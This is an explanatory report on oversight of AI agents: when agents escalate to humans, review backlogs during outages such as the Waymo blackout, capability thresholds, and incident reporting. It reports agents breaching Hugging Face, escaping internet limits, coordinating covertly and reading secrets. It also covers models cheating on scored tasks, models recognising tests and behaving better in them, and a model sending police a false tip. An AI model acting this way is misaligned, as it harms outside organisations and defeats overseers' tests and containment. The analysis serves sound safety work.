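| One unit of other work left | 3.60 | **3.55** |

An agent with other work should ask first here, because it can do that work while it waits for the answer, whereas a search would take time away from the work. The chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, yet the total cost is lower. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined. The firm therefore shouldn't judge its agents by how rarely they ask.

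With several agents, each question also delays the others. The paper's proposed policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, then uses this to decide which agents should search and which should ask. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. That was 18% lower than always asking and 29% lower than searching once and then asking.

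In a small trial, agents built on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol carried out purchasing tasks. When the person was rarely available and searches were costly, the policy saved 11% compared with one that ignored the other agents. The 11% comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely between them.

The model assumes that every answer is correct and that agents never act on a guess. It accounts for delay and effort but not for damage such as a deleted database. The firm can use it to decide when agents should ask about reversible work, but not whether they should ask before an irreversible action.

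### What to put in a request

The firm's 12 reviewers together answer 240 questions an hour, so each question gets three minutes. A reviewer who has to open the logs to understand the agent's request will use up that time before considering the answer. A usable request might look like this.

| Part of the request | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Delete the table "orders_old" from the shop's live database | The server that is holding the action |
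| Reason for asking | The work order does not list this table | The server |
| Evidence | A program last read the table three days ago; yesterday's trial restoration of the backup worked | Server and backup records |
| Agent's view | 90% sure that no program needs the table; has not checked the year-end accounts | The agent |
| Choices | Delete it, keep it, or rename it and wait 30 days | The agent |
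| If nobody answers by 15:30 | The table stays, and the agent does other work | The work order |

The reviewer can immediately see that something used the table this week and that renaming it would be safer. As with the firm's triggers, the most important facts come from records the agent cannot edit.

The request also needs to specify what the agent is 90% sure of. Xia and colleagues point out that a confidence signal can change meaning when someone else uses it. The agent's figure is about whether any program needs the table, but a hurried reviewer could read it as a 90% chance that deleting the table is right, which also depends on the shop's legal duty to keep records.

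*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI for recording such exchanges. The standard distinguishes a person who declines to decide from one who never replies. The firm needs this distinction too, because a reviewer who writes "I shouldn't decide this" has read the question and can pass it to someone with more authority. If nobody replies, the firm doesn't know whether anyone has seen the question.

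In CHAP's customer refund example, escalation depends on the size of the credit. A proposed credit above one limit goes to a reviewer. If the reviewer raises it above a second limit, another reviewer has to join the decision.

Silence must never count as approval for an irreversible action. The firm should give each question a deadline and, if the first reviewer hasn't answered, pass it to a second before then. If neither answers, the agent follows the last line of its request, which should state what it will do without a reply. That line needs as much thought as the question, because the agent will often have to rely on it when reviewers are overloaded.

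### An outage that triples the questions

On an ordinary day, the firm's agents ask 200 questions an hour and the reviewers can answer 240. Then a service that holds customers' instructions goes down for two hours. Agents that would have looked up the instructions have to ask instead, and the number of questions rises to 600 an hour.

Over the two hours, 1,200 questions arrive and the reviewers answer 480, which leaves 720 waiting. Once the service is back, the reviewers can answer only 40 more questions an hour than they receive, so the backlog takes 18 hours to clear. The general formula is:

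Time to clear = length of outage × (questions in the outage − capacity) ÷ (capacity − usual questions)

All the rates are per hour, so the recovery takes 2 × 360 ÷ 40 = 18 hours. Each minute of the outage adds nine minutes to the recovery. If reviewers take questions in order, one that arrives just as the outage ends will wait three hours. To keep up during the outage, they would have to answer each question in 72 seconds, and at that speed many of them would probably just click "approve".

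The firm has several ways to shorten the backlog.

| Change | Questions waiting after two hours | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 18 hours |
| Reviewers settle half of the extra questions with a few shared answers | 320 | 8 hours |
| Four more reviewers start when the outage ends | 720 | 6 hours |
| Four more reviewers work from the beginning | 560 | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| Four more from the beginning, and shared answers | 160 | 1 hour 20 minutes |

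Adding a third more reviewers cuts the recovery time by about three quarters, because it triples the spare capacity from 40 questions an hour to 120. A firm that staffs its review desk for ordinary days saves money until many agents need help at once.

### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

Driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, had to choose between continuing and asking for help on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that the car then waits until someone answers.

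The rule worked for several hours. Some lights were dark from noon, but Waymo reported no notable problems with them until about 5 p.m., when confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited. The company suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), blamed a backlog from a "concentrated spike" in requests and said the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

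Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative, citing trade secrets, would not disclose at a hearing on 9 January how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later, the company disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautions that not all of the stops were at dark traffic signals and that some were due to ordinary traffic.

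The city's records show that the waiting delayed emergency crews. In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building.

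The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually messaged Waymo's chief executive, first at 5:46 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). There had been a warning six months earlier, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

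Most of the reports to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. The suspension didn't remove the cars already on the street. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard for a system that treats each car's request separately.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help Waymo's cars worldwide. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), so each person covered about 36 cars if the whole fleet was on the road. The invented firm has 33 agents per reviewer. CBS News attributes the stalled cars to a loss of mobile service, but Waymo attributes them to the backlog.

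The design had two weaknesses. Each car sent its own request for help about the same power cut, and a car that got no answer stayed where it was, even in an intersection. Stopping is often safe when a single car is briefly uncertain, but it was not safe for a fleet during a blackout.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which is clearly an improvement. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context. This shortens the queue because the cars ask less often and decide more for themselves in unusual conditions, so its safety depends on how good those decisions are. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but that figure comes from Waymo. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for such failures.

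### Rationing questions when many agents lose the same information

The firm should first detect the surge in questions, which can't be seen from any single question. Its agents normally ask about 33 questions in ten minutes. An alert set at 60 questions in ten minutes would almost never go off by chance if the questions were unrelated, but it would go off about four minutes into the outage in the example. Waymo suspended rides about 55 minutes after its requests surged. A delay that long would add more than eight hours to the firm's recovery.

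When the alert fires, the firm should stop giving agents new jobs that depend on the missing service. The engineer on duty can then group the agents' questions by cause and send one answer to each group. A mistake in that answer would affect every agent that receives it, so the engineer should use group answers only to tell agents to wait, use a saved copy or do something else the firm can undo. Each irreversible action still needs its own approval.

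Reviewers should take the remaining questions in this order:

1. Cases where somebody outside the firm is already suffering harm, such as a shop that cannot take payments.
2. Agents that cannot reach a safe state without an answer.
3. Questions that hold up other agents.
4. Everything else, with the longest wait first.

The rank should come from the work order and the server's records, because agents that could set their own priority might all call their work urgent. A fixed order won't always be best, because Wang and colleagues prove that no score based on each task alone can always pick the right question. In their example, the person should answer an urgent question before a less urgent one. But when a third question arrives that only the person can answer, the less urgent one should go first, because the agent with the urgent question will probably find its own answer in the records,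 leaving the person free for the third question.

Their policy accounts for this, but in the small simulated cases it cost only 1.1% less on average than one that ignored the other agents. The saving rose to 12% with 48 tasks. The firm can start with the simple list and improve it later.

The firm can also reasonably let agents ask less about reversible work while the queue is long. OpenTable, a restaurant booking service, uses customer-service agents whose escalation thresholds can change when staff are short. Triggers for irreversible actions should stay the same, because agents are most likely to be working from old or incomplete information during an outage.

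Customers and emergency services need a separate phone line with its own staff. Moving one of the 12 reviewers to the phones would cut capacity to 220 questions an hour, and the backlog would take 38 hours to clear instead of 18. If two moved, it would never clear. The firm therefore has to find extra people for the phones, and should do so before an outage.

When the missing service returns, each agent should query it again before a reviewer opens the agent's question. If 400 of the 720 waiting agents find their answers and withdraw their questions, the reviewers can clear the remaining 320 in eight hours.

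## Capability thresholds when the tests give no clear reading

The firm's triggers respond to what an agent does or is about to do. AI developers also set triggers for what a model is able to do, called capability thresholds, so that they can add safeguards before anyone uses the ability to cause harm. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists nine developers that have these thresholds. Two of them, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most of the others.

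### Three developers' rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in several well-defended systems without human help, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*.

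The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. One covers AI systems that help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical and biological weapons, and another covers systems that replace the rare experts needed to design new types. A third covers systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers systems that automate research, especially AI research.

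Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) says it runs early-warning tests and applies some safeguards before a model reaches such a level. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

| Developer | Who decides | What happens when a test is inconclusive |
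|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff; a board committee oversees them | In practice, OpenAI has added safeguards when it could not rule a level out |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve | It depends on the wording of the threshold |
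| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | Broad release has to wait until that body approves a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough |

The Google DeepMind entries rely on a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. A rule that requires an approved safety case puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model, but the people who approve the case work for the company. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, calls the framework's governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

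Anthropic's thresholds require different levels of certainty. The sabotage threshold applies once it is "plausible" that a system could do the damage, so the extra duties apply even if this is uncertain. The research threshold applies if Anthropic "determines" that its conditions hold, so it may not apply while they are in doubt.

Anthropic's testing rules used to be more specific. One required a buffer between the tested model and a threshold, equal to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic dropped this rule in October 2024 because nobody could predict confidently how large the buffer should be. Since then it has relied more on written arguments about risk, which can use more kinds of evidence but are harder for people to check and agree on.

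### A time horizon with three values

Even when a threshold is a fixed number, it can be unclear whether a model has crossed it. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks by getting a passing score without doing the work as intended. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

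Suppose the invented firm requires a second, independent monitor for agents built on any model with a time horizon of 50 hours or more. The firm doesn't need the monitor if the model's time horizon is 11.3 hours, but does if it is 71 or 270 hours. To see how the same model could fall on either side of the threshold, suppose it makes 100 attempts at 50-hour tasks, completing 40 honestly, cheating on 30 and failing 30.

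| How the firm counts cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 40 of 100, or 40% | Below 50 hours |
| Not at all | 40 of 70, or 57% | Above 50 hours |
| As success | 70 of 100, or 70% | Above 50 hours |

No single way of scoring tests on which a model cheated is correct for every purpose. A customer who wants to know how much useful work an agent can do should count cheating as failure. Doing so for a safety trigger would be risky, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly, and finding a way around a test is itself a worrying skill. Counting cheating as success can overstate the model's ability, since fooling a weak scoring program may take little skill. The firm should use the highest score when deciding on a precaution that is easy to add, such as a second monitor, and record the cheating rate as a separate indicator.

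The choice of scoring rule also affects how soon the trigger fires. Suppose time horizons doubled every four months. If one rule scored a developer's latest model at 11.3 hours, the developer would reach 50 hours in about nine months. If another rule scored the same model at 270 hours, the developer would have passed 50 about ten months ago. The scoring rule alone shifts the date by roughly a year and a half, and a trigger of "50 hours" doesn't specify which rule to use.

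### Almost twice as fast

In November 2026 Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its own research threshold. The threshold is met if AI models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at least twice as fast as before. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the acceleration, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

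METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's researchers estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The interval includes the threshold of 2, so the estimate doesn't show whether the pace of progress has doubled.

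Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This figure is less decisive than it sounds because it is self-reported and because, under the policy, doubling researchers' productivity doesn't count as doubling progress.

People who knew the evidence well described it differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but called it "plausible" that these had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold looked already crossed, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The word "expect" gives her reading some support, since a company can expect a doubling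 before it has measured one.

Outsiders can't easily resolve an unclear test result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short item based on a Financial Times story.

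Anthropic must commission a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits important information. So if Anthropic finds that no model has crossed the threshold, it doesn't have to let outsiders check that finding. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request a review, and in this case Anthropic invited METR to conduct one.

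Anthropic also revised the definition in April and July 2026. In July it specified that a steady overall pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. It explained that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, which has "proven difficult to operationalize". The clarification is sensible, but a company that changes a threshold while its models may be close to it will have trouble convincing outsiders that the new definition is better and not just more convenient.

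### Tests that the model recognises

A test can also mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its analysis that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". The company's scaling policy also offers no guarantees about a technology that may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the firm runs 1,000 staged tests on an agent that breaks its limits in 5% of real jobs. The agent recognises 800 of the tests and behaves perfectly in them. It breaks its limits in 5% of the other 200, so the engineers see ten violations and record a rate of 1%. If they knew how many tests the agent had recognised, they could correct the figure:

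True rate = observed rate ÷ (1 − share of tests recognised)

With a share of 80%, this gives the correct 5%. But the engineers probably don't know the share. If it could be anything from 50% to 95%, the true rate could be from 2% to 20%. More tests of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow that range. The formula also assumes that the agent always behaves well when it recognises a test and never mistakes real work for one.

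The firm can reduce the problem by building staged tests from copies of real jobs and comparing the results with server records from ordinary work. A bad result is still informative, but a good one should be given less weight, as should an agent's reassuring account of its own reasoning.

### Acting on what nobody can rule out

When a test result is unclear, a developer can wait for proof of danger before acting, go by its best estimate, or act unless the tests rule out danger. OpenAI has used the third approach, often with the phrase "cannot rule out". The table applies all three approaches to the two measurements above.

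| Rule | GPT-5.6 Sol, invented threshold of 50 hours | Anthropic's rate of progress, threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act if even the lowest reading is over the threshold | No (11.3) | No (1.5) |
| Act if the middle reading is over it | Yes (about 71) | No (1.9) |
| Act if the highest reading is over it | Yes (over 270) | Yes (2.8) |

The three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol come from different scoring rules and don't form a confidence interval, so the comparison is rough. Still, the choice of scoring rule affects the outcome as much as the threshold does, and developers seldom state the rule beside the threshold.

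OpenAI applied the "cannot rule out" rule to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, before the model's release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI called the finding preliminary, had not classified Astra as Critical, and had taken the same approach to biology in 2025.

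OpenAI nevertheless paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and monitored all of the model's agentic uses, including training. Later that month it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, for models it was preparing to deploy. It also kept its largest planned run on hold and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Axios reported that OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The wider release began two days later.

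The precaution was right in this case. If OpenAI had waited for a firm classification, some of the restrictions might have come 25 days later. But the rule helps only if the tests come early enough. OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development, and its staff were already training and using Astra when the results came in.

A finding of "cannot rule out" also leaves open how good the safeguards have to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the framework's 2025 version for not stating a level of assurance, and argued that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

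### When the rule fires for every new model

As models improve, they may do so well on the available tests that none can show they are safe. Anthropic described this problem in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a research threshold in the policy then in force. It wrote that "confidently ruling out" that threshold was becoming harder and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like.

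Suppose a developer trains 20 models, one of which is dangerous, and a rule flags any model that the developer's tests can't clear. At first the tests can clear 90% of the harmless models, so the rule flags about two harmless models and the dangerous one, and roughly one flag in three is correct. Once the tests can't clear any model, the rule flags all 20, and a flag gives the developer no information beyond the known rate of one dangerous model in 20.

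Precautions may be worth taking even when the tests give no clear reading. Under the cost-loss rule, if the chance of harm is 5%, a precaution is justified when it costs less than 5% of the harm it would avert. Keeping the model's weights encrypted and monitoring its agents could easily meet that condition, but halting all training for months might not.

If a precaution applies to every model, the developer should make it a standing requirement that doesn't depend on an escalation trigger. Anthropic did something similar. It found it hard to rule out that the threshold had been reached, so it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The developer can then reserve escalation triggers for evidence that distinguishes one model from another.

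Each finding of "cannot rule out" also needs a deadline for trying to settle it and a description of the evidence that would do so. Otherwise it becomes a permanent label, like the orange alert at Kilauea. If doubt costs a developer money, the developer has a reason to build better tests, but also to choose tests that its models fail. Someone outside the company should therefore help choose the tests.

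### Do the thresholds bind?

Pausing is a bigger sacrifice for a developer than adding safeguards, so a commitment to pause is the harder test of whether the developer will keep to a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, included a promise to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic removed that unconditional promise in February 2026.

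Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do research on the most advanced models. The argument is serious, and Anthropic is open about the change. But the company also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment in anticipation of a problem. OpenAI already had a similar exception. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one.

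Anthropic replaced its promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. In the table, "highly capable" means a model has crossed the research threshold.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | "Clear evidence" about the competitors | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
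| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument that it is safe | "Strong evidence" about all of them | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | "Strong evidence" of the safeguard | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

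Both duties to delay apply only when Anthropic has good information about other companies' unreleased work, which those companies try to keep secret. Under "cannot rule out", by contrast, poor evidence triggers the safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information and will have to use its best judgement. It also remains free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so.

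*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts that the critic Nathan Calvin counts the change among his reasons for doubting the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including a delay to its Mythos model. Both can be right, since Anthropic has made sacrifices but an outsider can no longer predict from its policy when it will do so again.

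Developers did pause several times in 2026.

| Pause | What prompted it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: work on Astra that missed the security requirements | It could not rule out Critical cyber capability | The work meets the requirements |
| OpenAI, August: some reinforcement learning | Astra's capabilities and the intrusion at Hugging Face | Two weeks for most of it; longer for the largest run |
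| OpenAI, September: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training got around its internet restrictions | OpenAI resumed after 11 days |
| OpenAI, 28 September: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | The model meets OpenAI's safety standards; no date |
| Anthropic, 30 November: training of its next model | No incident; a higher safety standard | January at the earliest, if the company is satisfied |

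OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra did not clearly follow from a capability threshold, because the problem was the model's behaviour. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. In mid-November, OpenAI still cited it as a model it was holding back. A scheme that measured only what models can do could have let it through, so developers need a separate trigger for models that don't stay within their limits.

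The first pause also had the clearest condition for ending. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that teams would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their training runs to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This condition gives staff a reason to fix the problem, whereas they can wait out a pause of fixed length without fixing anything.

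Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend it if it isn't satisfied with progress on safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and that Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay and the staff moves are real sacrifices, but Anthropic set the standard for progress itself and will judge whether it has met it.

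### The values still missing

Amodei announced the delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also proposes legislation. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay on the same day proposing both shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The table lists the values in the proposals as Lotz, KTVU and Mathur describe them.

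| Proposal | Value given | Values left open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic waits before using a new model for research that improves later models | 14 days | How much better a model must be to count as one that "advances the frontier" |
| The law blocks training or deployment of models past "certain capability thresholds" unless safety improves to match | None | Which capabilities, what score on which test, and which improvements are enough |
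| Developers limit how far AI surpasses human intelligence | None | The unit of measurement, the permitted gap, and who may change it |
| Developers share safety standards for more powerful models | None | What counts as more powerful, and what each standard requires |

An essay can reasonably leave some of these questions open, since the people who would have to comply haven't yet negotiated them. Amodei's framework does address who decides. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a commercial release, or internal training and deployment, if they judged the risk unacceptable. An independent decision-maker would remove some of the conflict of interest in the current policies but would face the same unclear readings. If a law fixed a score without a rule for inconclusive results, regulators would have to argue about those results case by case.

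The firm can set its own small threshold as follows. Agents need a second, independent monitor if METR estimates their model's time horizon at 50 hours or more, counting cheating as success. The engineer on duty applies this rule before an agent on a new model gets write access. If METR hasn't published an estimate by then, or has published estimates both above and below 50 hours, the firm installs the monitor. It reconsiders after 90 days, when it repeats its staged tests.

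## When an incident must be reported outside the firm

A trigger can also require a firm to warn outsiders, such as a government or the owner of a system that an agent has entered. A warning is most useful if it arrives while the recipient can still limit the damage. In 2026, several warnings came weeks or months late.

### How long the warnings took

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. In October it disclosed less serious incidents, including a false tip about a murder that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police.

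The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the police statement in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When notice went out | Time from event to notice | Who noticed first |
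|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | 9 days | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 27 July | At least 88 days for the earliest | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days | Anthropic |
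| Anthropic model submits visa applications to the State Department | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | By 9 October | Four to five months for the first | Anthropic |

Of the 81 days before the police heard about the tip, 72 passed before Anthropic found it. A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by only six days, while faster detection could have shortened it by more than two months.

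The affected organisations rarely noticed the incidents on their own. Hugging Face did, and it published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. But the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Anderson's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* reports that the police website's filter had marked the tip as spam, and that police found it in their records only after Anthropic called. A developer therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its agents have caused no incidents.

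The table is also a poor guide to how often such incidents happen, since it contains only those that somebody looked for and disclosed. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised in September for another incident, in which an agent hacked an Australian health data portal.

Reading a sample of records would probably not have found the breaches much sooner. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and a model had entered an outside organisation's systems in six of them. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six. Using any outgoing connection as the trigger would have worked better, because the tests were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring logs in real time would have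 helped reveal the problem sooner.

### What OpenAI knew before the intrusion

OpenAI's staff had seen three warning signs in the seven weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face.

| Date | Evidence that staff had | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were exchanging messages on an improvised board and reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
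| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents that were misusing an internal server during a test | Staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator-level control of that server | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it with tighter access, and resumed the tests on 7 July |

OpenAI is now developing triggers based on severity, and its technical report gives three examples of behaviour that they may cover: attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of another company's security. Based on evidence that an internal team held, the first two occurred around 26 May, 46 days before the intrusion. That timing is weak support for the new triggers, because OpenAI wrote them with this incident in mind. Any alerts would also have needed to reach the right people. In early July, the leaders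 responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

The near-miss criterion of Gomez and colleagues is a fairer test because their ten cases did not include Hugging Face. Under this criterion, a near miss triggers an alert when it reveals a weakness that others share. That condition held by 5 July, because the agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that other companies also use. OpenAI told the software's maker on 6 July.

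Neither trigger would have led OpenAI to warn Hugging Face at that point, because the evidence concerned OpenAI's own server. The better response to the evidence of 5 July was to keep the tests stopped. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, and no alert led OpenAI to them until 19 July.

The two companies had one more chance to connect the two events. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI knew by then that its agents had taken over one of its own servers two weeks earlier. Hugging Face's investigation had found that server's address by 20 July, though perhaps not by the 17th. If the companies had compared recent incidents in that first conversation, they might have made the connection three days sooner. Anyone who contacts the victim of an attack should mention their own unexplained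 incidents, even if they see no link.

The response on 19 July was also slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. OpenAI later made it a rule to pause if nobody can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If that rule had applied to these tests, it would have stopped them at 12:33.

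Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). All three warning signs and the response fall outside that period. OpenAI is the only source for their dates, although a company would have little reason to invent warnings it had missed.

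### A false tip that fitted no trigger

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to the Philadelphia police while making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

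No trigger based on what Anthropic's staff knew could have fired on 18 July, because nobody had noticed the submission. On 28 September they knew about it, but the main published deadlines were for threats to life, damage to infrastructure and serious security breaches, none of which clearly covered a false tip in a spam folder. The invented firm's trigger would also have been hard to apply, since it compares an agent's actions with a list of permitted systems, and this model was choosing pages at random. A trigger for "any form submitted to an outside website during a test" would have fired at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July.

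Anthropic wrote that the incident and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the police replied that their safeguards had limited the impact, but that this didn't make it less serious for an AI system to pose as somebody with knowledge of a murder. They called the delay "unacceptable". Both had a point, but the developer's estimate of the harm is a bad basis for deciding whether to tell the people affected, because they know things the developer doesn't, such as whether a detective has already read the tip.

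### Which duties are law

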